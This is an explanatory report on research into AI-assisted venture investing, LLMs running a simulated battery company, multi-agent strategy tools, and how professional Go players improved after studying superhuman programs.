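|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 companies | 15 companies |
| $2 million | 15 companies | 31 companies |
| $10 million | 4 companies | 4 companies |
| $80 million | 1 company | None |
| **Total returned** | **$150 million** | **$102 million** |
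| **Multiple of money invested** | **3.0** | **2.0** |

Avoiding 15 failures gains the fund $30 million, but swapping the large success for an ordinary one costs it $78 million. The tool would be worth using if it made the fund miss the large success less than 30/78, or 38%, of the time. If the large success returned only $30 million, the tool would still be worth using even if the fund missed that success every time.

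A fund that uses AI to choose companies would probably misjudge the tool for years, because failures show up early while a stock-market listing can take a decade. The fund's accounts also leave out the successful companies it didn't back.

Scott Shane, who teaches entrepreneurship and manages a venture fund, disagrees with the usual emphasis on large successes. In CFA Institute's *Three Levers That Drive VC Returns* (2026), he argues that avoiding losses and paying less for each stake both raise returns more than a proportional improvement in finding extreme winners. His example is a portfolio of 100 investments of $1 million each, of which 60 return nothing, 25 return 1.8 times the money, ten return 5 times, four return 18 times and one returns 50 times.

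These add up to $217 million, though the article's total is $260 million. If six of the 60 failures had returned 1.8 times the money, the total would rise by 5%. A 10% better chance of finding the company that returns 50 times the money adds 2.3% on average, which supports Shane. But a 10% better chance of finding all five of the biggest successes adds 5.6%, so whether avoiding failures or finding successes adds more depends on how many of the biggest successes are counted. Shane also assumes that careful screening can remove obvious failures without removing extreme winners, which may not be true of screening by algorithm.

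### What venture firms bought after adopting data tools

*Data-driven Investors* (Bonelli, 2023) compared the investments of venture firms that adopted machine learning and similar tools with those of firms that didn't. The adopters were firms with their own platforms for tracking start-ups automatically. The software scored new start-ups using patterns in data on earlier ones.

Bonelli measured how familiar a start-up looked by comparing its business description with those of start-ups in the same industry that venture firms had already funded. After adopting the tools, venture firms shifted their investments towards start-ups that scored high on this "backward similarity". Among these familiar companies, they got better at picking ones that survived and raised more money. But they became less likely to back companies that later listed on a stock exchange or obtained highly cited patents.

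Cautious firms might be the ones that buy such tools, in which case the tools wouldn't be the cause. HEC Paris' *How AI Skews VC Funding Away From Breakthroughs*, an interview with Bonelli, explains that the study addressed this by looking at what happened when Amazon began renting out computing power, which made it much cheaper to start a software or web company. Venture firms that invested in the affected industries then had more start-ups to screen, and so more reason to automate. Bonelli used this to separate the effect of the tools from the character of the firms. The method has a limitation, because cheaper computing may also have changed what kinds of start-ups were looking for money.

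The pattern has two likely causes. First, a program that learns from past companies has little relevant data when a company resembles none of them. Second, the program may predict only whether a company will succeed, and not how much it will return. Suppose one start-up has a 60% chance of returning three times the money invested, and another has a 5% chance of returning 100 times. A tool that ranks companies by their chance of success will put the first one on top, even though the second is worth far more on average, at 5 times the money compared with 1.8.

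*Breaking Network Barriers in the Era of Data-Driven Venture Capitalists*, a related ECGI study, found that data tools can widen a search geographically. It counts a venture firm as data-driven from the year it hires its first data scientist or someone in a similar job. After that, firms invested more often outside the traditional venture hubs, and those investments were more likely than ones in the hubs to reach a listing or a valuation above $1 billion. This is compatible with Bonelli's result, since a firm can find a familiar kind of software company in an unfamiliar city. It's less clear how the large successes outside the hubs fit with the overall drop in large successes that Bonelli found. Part of the answer may be that this study compares places, while Bonelli compares firms with and without the tools.

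Both studies are mainly about older machine learning. An LLM is trained on far more than past venture deals and can reason about a business that has no close precedent, so it may narrow a portfolio less. But the experts in the Beijing competition predicted patents better than GPT-4o and DeepSeek, and LLMs tend to favour fashionable strategies.

### The founders that investors overrate

Machine learning can also reveal good companies that investors overlook. Lyonnet and Stern (2025), in *Machine Learning About Venture Capital Choices*, looked for them in French official records. Most venture capital research covers only companies that received funding, so it can't show how the rejected ones turned out. The French statistics office surveys founders soon after they register a company, and tax files record how each company does later, whether or not it had investors.

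Lyonnet and Stern trained a program on 84,583 companies founded in 1998, 2002 and 2006, then used it to predict how much revenue 37,353 companies founded in 2010 would have five years later. The program used only facts that an investor could easily learn at the start, such as the founder's education, the industry and plans to hire. The researchers compared its top 120 companies with the about 120 companies from 2010 that venture investors had backed.

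Investors had chosen better than chance. Their companies earned more than the average new company, and half of them ranked above the 83rd percentile for predicted probability of an exit, meaning a sale or a stock-market listing. But the program's picks included fewer failures and more top performers than the investors' picks. The researchers then estimated how different choices would have changed investors' returns, measured as a multiple of the money invested.

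| Change to the portfolio | Estimated change in the multiple |
|---|---|
| Drop the 10% of backed companies with the worst predictions | +9% |
| Drop the worse half | +40% |
| Invest in the best-predicted companies from the same industries and places | +50% |
| Invest only in the top 1% of all predictions | Nearly +200% |

Most of the possible gain comes from companies that investors missed. Dropping the worse half of the companies they backed helps less than it may seem to. If investors had put the same amount into each company, a 40% gain from dropping the worse half means that half still returned about 60% as much as the average.

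The percentages are rough, because nobody knows what an investor would have earned from a company that never sold a stake. Lyonnet and Stern estimated it from revenue, typical sale prices and the usual terms of French deals. Revenue after five years can also be misleading, since a wholesaler may have large sales but little room to grow, while a company developing a drug may have no sales yet. When the researchers trained the program to predict exits instead, its picks had only as many exits as the investors' picks. That comparison is also unfair, because venture investors push their companies towards an exit and the program's picks mostly had no such help. Some of the overlooked founders may not have wanted investors. The gap shrank, but didn't disappear, when the researchers considered only companies that resembled the backed ones in industry, ambitions and need for money.

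A similar American study by Diag Davenport found a smaller gain from removing bad investments. According to LeCompte's *Machines Smarter than Expert Investors?*, the study covered 16,054 start-ups from accelerators. Replacing the predictably bad investments with a stock-index fund would have raised investors' total return by 10%, before fees.

The French records also show which founders investors preferred:

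| Share of founders in the 2010 group | All companies | Backed by venture investors | Program's top 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates of elite schools | 6% | 27% | 11% |
| Based in Paris | 8% | 21% | 7% |
| Women | 28% | 9% | 14% |

Investors may have had good reasons for some of these preferences, so Lyonnet and Stern compared founders with the same predicted chance of an exit. Elite graduates were still about three times as likely to get venture money as their prospects justified, founders in Paris about twice as likely, and men 1.4 times as likely.

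They attribute this to investors exaggerating a real difference. Suppose 20% of founders in the top 1% went to an elite school, compared with 6% of the rest. A founder from an elite school then has about a 3.3% chance of reaching the top 1%, which is well above the 1% average but still low. An investor who pictures famous founders, many of them elite graduates, may forget how many others had the same degree and failed.

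Training data may partly explain why the French program could find overlooked companies while the adopters in Bonelli's study ended up with more familiar ones. The French program learned from all new companies, including those that investors had ignored. A venture firm's own tool usually learns from start-ups that already attracted investors, and it may learn those investors' preferences too. The French result is also a retrospective calculation, whereas Bonelli studied the investments firms made. A fund that wants to find overlooked companies should therefore check whether the tool's training data included companies nobody backed.

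### Asking about feasibility or novelty first

The order in which people see AI advice can also affect what they choose. *The Mean-variance Innovation Tradeoff in AI-Augmented Evaluations* (Erasmus University Rotterdam, 2026) describes a field experiment in which Cyrille Grumbach, Jacqueline Ng Lane and Georg von Krogh tested this with 353 evaluators. The evaluators chose among many solutions to a problem, with AI recommendations about each solution's feasibility, meaning whether it could work, and its novelty. Some saw the feasibility advice first, and others saw the novelty advice first.

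People selected more innovative solutions on average when they considered feasibility first, but the innovativeness of their selections varied more when they considered novelty first. The idea behind the experiment is that people can't weigh both qualities at once, so the one they consider first determines which solutions are left to compare on the other.

Compared with a fixed written explanation, advice from an interactive chatbot also widened the spread but lowered the average. This finding came from an unplanned later analysis, so it needs a second test.

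A venture fund may prefer a wider spread of outcomes even if the average is lower. Suppose companies' eventual success follows a bell curve, and only those that score above 3 earn enough to pay for the whole fund. The spreads and averages below are invented.

| | Feasibility first | Novelty first |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.3 | 0 |
| Standard deviation | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Chance that a company scores above 3 | 0.35% | 1.05% |
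| Chance of at least one such company in 50 | 16% | 41% |

A fund that puts novelty first also backs more very bad companies, but it can't lose more than it invested in each. A company choosing one new product, or a fund that must return some money every year, has good reason to prefer the higher average. Even in this example, 59% of funds that put novelty first would have no large success.

The experiment measured how innovative the selected solutions were, not their financial returns. Greater variation in innovativeness helps a fund only if the most innovative companies are also the ones with a chance of a very large return. A fund could test the order of the advice on its own applications at little cost by showing half its analysts the advice on novelty first and comparing their shortlist with the other half's.

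### AI and stock pickers

Stock market investors can spread money over hundreds of shares and trade every day, so a small gain in average accuracy is worth more to them than to a venture fund. In *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine* (2024), Sean Cao, Wei Jiang, Junbo Wang and Baozhong Yang compared professional analysts with an "AI analyst", a set of machine-learning models that used company reports, industry trends and economic data. The AI analyst predicted share returns better than most human analysts.

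People forecast better than AI when knowledge of the particular company was crucial, for example when much of its value lay in intangible assets or when it was in financial distress. AI did better when there was a great deal of public information. Forecasts that combined the two were more accurate than the AI's alone and had far fewer extreme errors. The study used models that predate today's LLMs, which can read contracts, interviews and news much as an analyst would, so the human advantage has probably shrunk.

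In *Generative AI and Asset Management* (2024), Jinfei Sheng, Zheng Sun and colleagues inferred which investment companies relied on generative AI from how closely their trades followed signals from an LLM. Use by hedge funds rose sharply after ChatGPT's release, and those that adopted it earned 2% to 4% a year more, after adjusting for risk, than those that didn't.

Funds actually made these trades, so the result is less open to a problem with many tests of LLM trading on past prices, which is that the model may remember those prices from its training. But funds with better analysts may have adopted AI first, and comparing each fund with its own earlier results removes only part of that difference. The gain also comes from a period when many competitors weren't yet using the same models.

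### When rivals use the same tool

A correct forecast earns an investor money only if the price doesn't already reflect it. Suppose a tool correctly estimates that a start-up is worth $10 million. If only one fund has the tool, the founder may accept an offer that values her company at $6 million, and each dollar the fund invests buys $1.67 of value. Once a second fund gets the same estimate, it can offer $7 million and still expect a profit. If enough funds bid this way, the price approaches $10 million, and the founder gets the benefit of the forecast while the funds' expected profit disappears, even though the tool is as accurate as before.

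The stock market shows signs of this. Alejandro Lopez-Lira and Yuehua Tang found in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* that an LLM's reading of news headlines predicted later returns, and that profits from trading on it fell as more investors used LLMs. Venture deals are private and slow, so their prices may take longer to adjust. The French estimates have the same weakness, since they assume that investors could have bought the overlooked companies on ordinary terms. Lyonnet and Stern calculate that the program's picks would lose their advantage only if investors had received terms worse than about 92% of actual deals. A bidding war among funds using the same program could make terms that bad.

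Companies that every tool rejects may become cheaper to invest in, and a fund with a different source of information could do well by backing some of them. Funds that use the same tool also share the same blind spots. If they all screen out a new kind of company, it may be unable to raise money, whereas before it needed only one investor who disagreed with the others.

Drug research offers some evidence on the value of that variety. In a paper listed in the Strategy Science programme, William Miles, Ashish Arora and Sharique Hasan measured how many different biological targets companies pursued within each class of drug. When variety was one standard deviation higher, the chance that at least one drug reached the market was 26.8 percentage points higher, but the share of projects that succeeded in early development was 3.9 points lower. An investor who looked only at the success rate of individual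 projects would have judged the more varied classes to be worse.

The same paper found that companies with many projects spread them over more targets, while companies with one project tended to crowd into the most promising target. A fund with 50 investments can also spread them, but it loses that advantage if it applies one score to all of them.

### How to notice a portfolio narrowing

A fund can check now whether its new investments are becoming more similar to earlier start-ups. It can copy Bonelli's measure by having software compare each new company's description with those of earlier start-ups in the same industry, then plotting the average similarity by year. Checking whether the fund backs fewer large successes would take ten years, and such successes are too rare for a count to be informative.

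The fund should calculate the same average for everyone who applied. If applicants have become more alike, the portfolio will too, whatever tool the fund uses. If only the portfolio has become more alike, the fund's selection is the cause. The fund can also compare its portfolio with the wider market. Stanford reports that companies developing or using AI made up 46.5% of early-stage American venture deals in 2025, so a fund with half its new investments in such companies was close to the average.

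Next, the fund should find out at which stage unusual companies drop out, because software now often does the first sort. Saïd Business School's *Algorithms are deciding which startups get seen by venture capitalists* describes a qualitative study which found that partners at venture firms look at fewer start-ups directly because AI filters them first. For each stage from application to investment, a fund can record the share of companies with low similarity scores, the share whose founders lack elite degrees and the share based outside the main hubs. If unusual companies make up 30% of applicants, 10% of those the software passes on and 10% of investments, their share is falling at the software stage, and telling the partners to be more adventurous won't help.

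The failure rate is also worth watching, though a fall isn't always good news. Industry Ventures suggests that a venture fund should expect to lose money on 35% to 70% of its investments, and cites a top-performing fund from 2004 that lost money on 40%. If a fund's rate drops to 20% after it adopts an AI tool, it may have become very good at choosing companies, or it may have stopped taking risks. To tell which, the fund can record, when it makes each new investment, how large the company would have to become to return 50 times the money and who its customers would be, and then judge whether that is plausible.

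Once a year, the fund can also check which of the rejected companies in its forecast log have reached a milestone, such as a $100 million valuation. Every fund misses some, so what the missed companies have in common matters more than how many there are. If most of them had low scores from the tool but a partner who wanted to meet them, the fund should let each partner back one or two low-scoring companies a year and track those investments separately.

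## Letting AI make a whole series of strategic decisions

Running a company takes a long series of decisions, and each one changes the options for the next. If the refrigerator-sensor founder sets her price too low in the first year, she will have less money for her safety certificate in the second. She may not see the resulting loss of hospital sales until the fourth, and by then she will have based many more decisions on the same mistake.

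Decisions that each look sensible can also fail in combination. Suppose the sensor needs $600,000 of research on its battery before hospitals will buy it, and she can spend $200,000 a year. If she spends it all on the battery, she has a product in three years. If she divides it equally among five improvements, the battery gets $40,000 a year and takes 15 years.

### Eight years in charge of a battery company

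In *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, Allen and McDonald (2026) put LLMs in charge of a fictional battery manufacturer for eight simulated years. Business schools use the simulation, Back Bay Battery, to teach innovation. The company starts with 80% of its revenue from an established type of battery and 20% from supercapacitors, a newer way of storing energy. Foreign competition cuts sales of the established batteries around year four, and supercapacitors need several years of focused research before their sales can grow quickly.

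Each year, the model received sales figures, customer preferences, research results and market news. It then gave 14 numbers, or 112 over a full run, to set its sales forecasts, prices and research spending. These choices affect one another. Research spending can't exceed 3% of forecast revenue, so a higher forecast allows more research, but the manager loses the job if sales fall 50% below forecast in any year or stay more than 20% below it for over three years. The manager also loses the job if the company makes a loss three years in a row.

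Nobody told the models whether to aim for profit, revenue or growth. Allen and McDonald scored each run as

score = (profit + revenue + new-technology revenue)/3

after rescaling each item so that the worst run got 0 and the best got 1. Profit is the total for the whole run. New-technology revenue is what supercapacitors earned in the final year, and revenue is everything else the company earned from sales during the run.

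Models might have been trained on text about this simulation, so the researchers renamed the company, its products and its customers and rewrote the briefing. When they asked six models how to win Back Bay Battery, four gave detailed answers. None could give useful advice about "EnergyCo", the new name. This is weak evidence that the disguise worked, because the question contained only an invented name, while the disguised simulation kept the original numbers and structure, which a model could recognise.

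### Better scores until early 2025, then worse ones

The researchers tested 21 commercial models and 13 open ones, and compared them with the first attempts of 249 MBA students.

| Models | Score compared with the average student |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | Well below |
| o3-mini, o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.0 Flash | Above |
| o3, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 | Below |

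The students are only a rough comparison. They played outside class while taking a course that covered this kind of technological change, so they probably expected the new product to matter.

GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made high profits but invested little in supercapacitors. Gemini 2.5 Pro described one such choice as "preserving our limited capital for the core business". These models also tended to lose the manager's job earlier, which lowered their total revenue. But GPT-5 and o3 had the same weakness in an easier version of the simulation where managers couldn't lose the job.

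The three models did only slightly better when told to maximise revenue from the new technology while keeping the old business profitable. Models such as o3-mini did much worse with this instruction, because they overspent on supercapacitors and soon lost the job. A founder who gives an AI one emphatic goal may get a similar result.

Release date alone doesn't explain the decline. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini have the same version date, April 16, 2025, yet o4-mini came second and o3 scored below the students. The winner, o3-mini, often succeeded by pricing cautiously, which kept it in the job, but it did noticeably worse in the easier version. GPT-5.2, which the researchers tested in December 2025, came first in that version. The study's newest models date from that time, so its results may not apply to the much stronger models of late 2026. The researchers have shared their code through a results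 page, *BBB Benchmark*, so others can test newer models.

### How much one simulated market can show

Two of the three items in the score reward growth. Across the AI runs, final supercapacitor revenue had a correlation of 0.76 with the revenue item but only 0.20 with profit. The invented example below shows how much this can matter.

| | Profit | Revenue | New technology | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
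| Cautious manager | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Balanced manager | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

If profit has weight w and the other two items share the rest, the cautious manager's score is 0.8w + 0.2(1 − w), which is above 0.6 when w is more than two-thirds. An owner who needs income now might therefore prefer the cautious manager, and nobody had told the models that the owner wanted anything else.

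A more serious limitation is that every run used the same market, where patient investment in supercapacitors always pays off. If the new technology had failed, the cautious models would have been right. Hundreds of runs can measure precisely how a model performs in this market, but not whether it can tell a promising technology from a bad one. Researchers could test that with many simulated markets, including some where the new product fails.

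Csaszar and colleagues raise a related objection, that a simulation has known payoffs and so doesn't test foresight about a truly uncertain future. Their Kickstarter tournament did test that foresight, but only with single forecasts. Researchers can use both methods, with simulations to test whether a model handles delay and limited budgets and live forecasts to test whether it understands a real market.

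### A team of AI agents

A company could divide strategic work among several specialised AI models instead of relying on one general model. *Beyond Black Boxes*, by Arnaldo Camuffo, Alfonso Gambardella, Saeid Kazemi and Abhinav Pandey, describes such a system, called Aristotle. Its ten AI assistants help a manager define a problem, develop a theory of how a business would create value, and test and revise that theory.

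The researchers tested only a small version of the system, with a coordinator, a brainstormer and a coach, but without the assistants that define the problem and test the theory. In December 2024, 976 managers from an online panel each wrote a plan for a profitable start-up that would halve restaurant food waste within five years. They then revised it alone, with GPT-4o or with the three-agent system, which also ran on GPT-4o. The experiment was randomised, but each person revised one plan once, and no company carried out any of the plans.

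| Change after revision, compared with people without AI | GPT-4o | Three-agent system |
|---|---|---|
| Managers' own estimate of the chance of success | +1.7 points | +3.3 points |
| Experts' estimate of the chance of success | +6.2 points | −0.9 points |
| Experts' quality rating, from 1 to 5 | +0.26 | −0.03 |

The small negative figures for the three-agent system are indistinguishable from zero. On average, the system made managers more optimistic without improving their plans, while ordinary GPT-4o did improve them. The increase in optimism was especially large, at 8.4 points, among the 113 participants with PhDs, with no clear gain in quality. Of all participants who used the three-agent system, 64% asked only one question.

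The 184 managers with at least ten years' experience did better. With the three-agent system, their quality rating rose by 0.42 more than that of similar managers without AI. The researchers describe this as a gain without inflated confidence, but these managers' confidence in their theories also rose by 0.39 on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.23 for all users of the system. Experienced managers who used GPT-4o gained 0.20 in quality, and the difference between the two gains is about as large as the standard error of either, so the result does not show that experienced managers need a specialised system.

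A company thinking of paying for a team of agents should therefore test it against an ordinary chatbot first. The full version of Aristotle might do better, particularly over a series of decisions, because the missing assistants would help a manager learn from results.

### When every company follows its AI

Even if AI ran each company well, the market as a whole could stagnate. *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* (Neshenko and Ryall, 2026) explores this with a theoretical model of competing firms. Each firm's AI learns from results which of the available business models to use. The firms settle on the choices that seem best to them, and these can bring high profits for a long time. But the firms stop trying new options long before they have tried them all, so they may miss better ones.

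A simpler example shows why success can discourage experiments. Suppose a company must give up a year's profit to test a business model that has a 20% chance of raising its profit to $12 million a year.

| Current yearly profit | Cost of the test | Expected gain per year afterwards | Years to recover the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 million | $4 million | 0.2 × $8 million = $1.6 million | 2.5 |
| $8 million | $8 million | 0.2 × $4 million = $0.8 million | 10 |

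An AI that plans five years ahead would run the test at the less profitable company and skip it at the other.

In Neshenko and Ryall's model, people can restart the search by adding a business model that wasn't among the AI's options, but managers may reasonably decide not to because the existing arrangement is so profitable. The model's conclusions depend on its assumptions about how AI learns, and an AI that could invent its own options might not get stuck in the same way.

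### Can AI form a new theory of a business?

The main disagreement in *Can AI Do Strategy?* (2026), a set of short essays, is whether AI can invent such options. Teppo Felin argues that it can't, because it recombines patterns from the past, while strategists form theories about what could cause a future that doesn't exist yet.

Felin and Matthias Holweg illustrate this with an imaginary LLM trained in 1633 on all the scientific writing of the time. It would contradict Galileo's claim that the Earth moves round the Sun, because most of its training text did. Felin adds that researchers in Zurich have trained models on old texts, with cutoffs as early as 1913, and that these models also repeat the dominant beliefs of their time.

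But most educated people in 1633 would have rejected Galileo's claim too. The example shows that an LLM couldn't have matched Galileo by reading alone, but not what it could have done with a telescope and a way to test its ideas.

Felipe Csaszar, who led the Kickstarter study, replies that people also learn only from the past. He thinks AI can do strategy if researchers find ways to check its results. In his view, it needn't reason like a person, just as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. Chess and Go programs combine a rough judgement of each position with a search through a huge number of moves. An AI system could search business models similarly, with some agents proposing plans and others criticising them or playing competitors.

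Felin answers that there are far too many combinations to search without a theory of which ones matter. A list of 1,000 business ideas contains about 166 million groups of three. If nearly all are useless and an evaluator wrongly approves one useless group in a thousand, about 166,000 bad plans remain. A Go program can play a game to the end, when the winner is clear, but a company may need years to learn whether a plan works. Csaszar's proposal therefore depends on finding faster tests that still predict success. He suggests starting with benchmarks such as forecasting how investors will react to a company's announcement.

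Karim Lakhani, another contributor, argues that critics compare AI with an ideal strategist, when real executives rely on rules of thumb and incomplete information. He also points out that people recombine old ideas, and that the Wright brothers built on 30 years of aviation research. Comparing AI with real executives is a fair way to decide whether to use it, but it doesn't answer Felin's claim that AI can't produce the rare new theory.

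### What would settle the dispute

The introduction to the special issue, also titled *Can AI Do Strategy?*, calls its four levels of strategic reasoning the causal ladder. The founder's questions at each level might be:

| Level | Question |
|---|---|
| 1. Predict a trend | How many sensors will restaurants order next month? |
| 2. Predict the effect of a familiar action | What will happen if we repeat last year's 10% discount? |
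| 3. Predict the effect of an untried action | What if we rented out sensors, as engine makers charge by the hour? |
| 4. Invent a new account of how a business could work | Could we make spoiled medicine so rare that insurers would pay us? |

Both sides accept that AI is useful at level 1. According to the introduction, McBride argues in *Mean Articulation Machines* that current AI is very good at finding patterns but has limited ability to work out causes. If so, AI should have increasing difficulty from level 2 upwards. Felin's objection is strongest at level 4. Csaszar expects AI to improve at any level where researchers can score its answers.

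The existing experiments provide little evidence about level 4. The analogy study tested part of level 3 and found that LLMs rarely missed a useful analogy but often applied a wrong one. Csaszar predicts that groups of debating agents will do better than a single prompt. The three-agent system in *Beyond Black Boxes* didn't beat GPT-4o on average, but its agents divided up users' questions instead of debating, so this wasn't a direct test of the prediction.

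In a stronger test, AI systems and people would propose business models that nobody has tried. They would explain why each idea should work and predict something that most experts doubt, such as that insurers will pay for sensors. Companies would then test the predictions. If the AI's unlikely predictions came true at least as often as the people's, Felin's claim would be hard to maintain. If AI kept improving on benchmarks but its new theories kept failing, Csaszar's approach would look inadequate. The two sides would have to agree beforehand on what counts as new, because almost any successful idea looks like a recombination of existing ones afterwards.

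### How much to hand over

A company can give AI control before anyone settles this argument. The special issue's introduction describes the amount of control with a second scale, the delegation ladder:

| AI's role | Example at the sensor company |
|---|---|
| Analyst | Summarises competitors' announcements |
| Adviser | Suggests three markets to enter |
| Manager with limits | Adjusts online prices within a fixed range |
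| Chief executive | Chooses the hospital market and commits the money |

An AI can take a role further down the table only if feedback is frequent, losses are limited, the goal is clear and someone is accountable for the result. A pricing program may need only the first two levels of the causal ladder to take the third role, while an AI with a brilliant new theory might remain an adviser because nobody can check the theory in time.

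The founder could reasonably let an AI adjust her online advertising every day. She would see about 90 daily results in a quarter, and with a limit of $50 a day she could lose at most $4,500. Choosing between hospitals and restaurants would give her one result after a year or more, and a mistake could use up all her money. For that choice, she should use the AI as an adviser.

She also has to choose the AI's goal carefully. If she judges it by quarterly profit, it could raise that profit by cancelling work on the hospital certificate, much as GPT-5 neglected supercapacitors. She can prevent this by setting the certificate budget herself and not letting the AI change it.

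## How professional Go players' reasoning changed after AI surpassed them

A founder who chooses a market herself may still hope to get better at such choices by studying what AI would do. The best evidence on whether people learn this way comes from professional Go players. Since 2017 they have trained with programs that no human can beat, but they are not allowed to use them during matches, so any improvement in their play is their own.

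In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Lee and other experts had expected him to win all five. DeepMind didn't release AlphaGo, so professionals could only study its games. They got access to superhuman programs in 2017, when an updated version of Leela appeared in February and Leela Zero followed in October.

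### How a program prices a move

Archives record every move of professional games, and a Go program can estimate each side's chance of winning from any position, including one from 1950. Suppose the move the program rates highest would leave Black with a 54% chance of winning, but the player picks one that leaves 51%. The player's move is 3 percentage points worse than the program's.

Shin, Kim and colleagues, in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, a 2023 study, turned this cost into a score:

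quality = 100 − (chance after the program's move − chance after the player's move)

*How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023; accepted by the Strategic Management Journal in 2025) averages the points each player lost over their first 15 moves by departing from an AI program's choices. If Black's move scores 97 and the program's scores 100, Black loses 3 points. A player who matches the program nine times, loses 2 points on each of five moves and loses 12 on another has an average loss of 22/15, or about 1.5 points per move.

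When an LLM agrees with investors about a business plan, both may be wrong. A Go program's judgement has much better support, because the program wins games. However, Choi and his co-authors graded moves with Leela Zero, a program that professionals had trained with, so players who copied its quirks would get better marks even if the quirks were useless. Shin and colleagues used a different program, KataGo, and also found an improvement, so quirks are unlikely to explain much of it.

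### Better moves and newer ones

Shin and his co-authors graded the first 60 moves of professional games played between 1950 and 2021, more than 5.8 million moves in total. Move quality hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016.

The researchers also measured novelty. They found the first move in each game that made its sequence different from every earlier game in the archive, and subtracted that move's number from 60. A game that first became new at its tenth move scored 50. After 2016 the scores jumped, meaning that players were departing from earlier games sooner, even though scores should drift downwards as the archive grows and more sequences have already been played.

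The next table compares the quality of novel moves with that of all other, familiar moves. The values, calculated from the study's regression, show the difference in chance of winning, in percentage points, relative to familiar moves before AI.

| | Before superhuman AI | After |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar moves | 0 | +0.60 |
| Novel moves | −0.61 | +0.50 |

Before AlphaGo, novel moves were usually worse than familiar ones, as Scientific American's *AI's Victories in Go Inspire Better Human Game Playing* also explains. Afterwards, novel moves improved more than familiar ones, nearly closing the gap.

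The study has only weak evidence that novelty caused the improvement, although its title suggests it did. By this definition, a game has one novel move among its first 60, so the extra 0.5 points that novel moves gained add less than 0.01 to the average improvement of about 0.6. This calculation doesn't account for the possibility that an early novel move might lead to better moves later in the game. Shin and his co-authors list the causal link as a question for future research.

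### Which players improved

Choi and his co-authors looked more closely at the years around the release of Leela. They graded 749,190 moves, exactly 30 from each of 24,973 games that 1,241 professionals played between 2015 and 2019. (The figure of 750,990 that some accounts give comes from a 2021 draft, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?*, which had 60 more games.)

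Before the release, the average opening move lowered the player's chance of winning by 2.47 percentage points. Afterwards, this loss was 0.76 points smaller, a fall of about 30%. The improvement grew from roughly 0.2 points in the first full quarter to as much as 1.3 points later, which is consistent with players learning gradually. Large errors became about a third less common.

| Comparison | Result |
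|---|---|
| Players under 27 and older players | The young improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points more |
| Weakest fifth and strongest tenth | Cost fell by up to 49% for the weakest and 45% for the strongest |
| China and South Korea compared with Japan | China and South Korea improved more |

Nobody recorded how much each professional used the programs, so the researchers used age and country as rough proxies. Public interest in AlphaGo, measured by Google searches, was about 25 times as high in China as in Japan.

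*Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021) provides a more direct comparison, between South Korean professionals doing military service, who had little access to AI, and other Korean professionals. The players in the military showed almost no improvement while the others got better, which makes it more likely that the AI programs caused the gains. But soldiers could play in a tournament at most once a month, so they were also short of practice, and with so few games a modest improvement would be hard to detect.

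Better moves can't raise everyone's results, because each game has one winner and one loser. But young players' share of wins against older players rose from 53.1% to 58.5%. After adjusting for rank and other differences, Choi and his co-authors estimate that young players' overall chance of winning rose by 2.4 percentage points. Their better opening moves accounted for only about a fifth of that increase.

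The improvement was much smaller than some accounts suggest. Henrik Karlsson, whose essay brought the finding to a wide audience, claimed that within a few years the weakest professionals were better than the strongest had been before AI. A reader commented that the research doesn't show this, and the published numbers support the reader. Individual players' average point losses had a standard deviation of 0.67 points, so a gain of 0.76 is about 1.1 standard deviations. If those losses follow a bell curve, an average player's openings improved to about the 87th percentile of the old standard. This is a big change for three years, but it leaves the weakest players well short of the old champions.

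### Does the improvement stop at move 60?

The most serious criticism of this research is that players have only memorised AI's opening patterns. In *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, a competitive player who writes as tuesdaybornwhale argues that professionals got better only up to move 60, before the moves that decide most games.

The claim that players improved only in the first 60 moves goes back to the 2021 study of Korean players, but the number 60 doesn't match its results. That study numbered each player's moves separately and found gains in each player's first 50 moves, or about the first 100 on the board, and none in moves 51 to 140. An average game lasted 216 moves, so the gains covered nearly half the game, compared with 28% for the first 60 moves. The number 60 is the cutoff in the 2023 study, which covered only the early moves because Shin and his co-authors expected most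 of the learning to be there. Its tests by stage found gains up to move 50 on the board, so the improvement seems to fade somewhere between moves 50 and 100.

Choi and his co-authors' figures allow a rough check. Young players' extra gain was 0.203 points per move over the first 30 moves and 0.050 over the first 180. If all of it came from the first 30, the average over 180 would be

0.203 × 30/180 = 0.034

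The measured figure is higher, so young players probably gained a little after move 30 as well. This small difference could come entirely from moves 31 to 60, at about 0.1 points each, or from a gain of 0.02 points on every later move. These averages can't show which, so the critic could be right about the end of the game.

Scoring moves by their effect on the chance of winning may also hide progress late in the game. On an empty board, tuesdaybornwhale's program gives White a 60% chance of winning with 7.5 points of compensation for moving second, and 44% with 6.5. One point of territory therefore changes the chance of winning by 16 percentage points when the game is even, but it changes almost nothing when one side is far ahead. If both players now open better, they may reach the middle of the game closer to level, where the same mistake reduces the chance of winning by more. Players could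 be giving up less territory through mistakes while reducing their chance of winning by as much as before. Nobody seems to have tested this, but researchers could do so by grading late moves in points of territory. Better play after the opening could explain the remaining four-fifths of young players' extra wins, but so could young players improving for reasons unrelated to AI.

### What players may have memorised

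Even in the opening, players might be making better moves from memory alone. The 2023 study included several tests of this possibility, and the critic has answers to most of them.

| Test | Result | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the 40% of moves that match the program's first choice | The rest still improved | Players also know the program's other good choices |
| Examine moves 21 to 50, when 99% of games are already unique | Quality still rose | The whole board is new, but each corner may be familiar |
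| Examine replies after an opponent leaves the program's preferred line | Quality still rose | The opponent's move may be a well-known alternative |
| Add 600,000 moves from AI games to the archive, dated just before AlphaGo's win | Novelty still rose | New combinations of known corner patterns would still count as novel |

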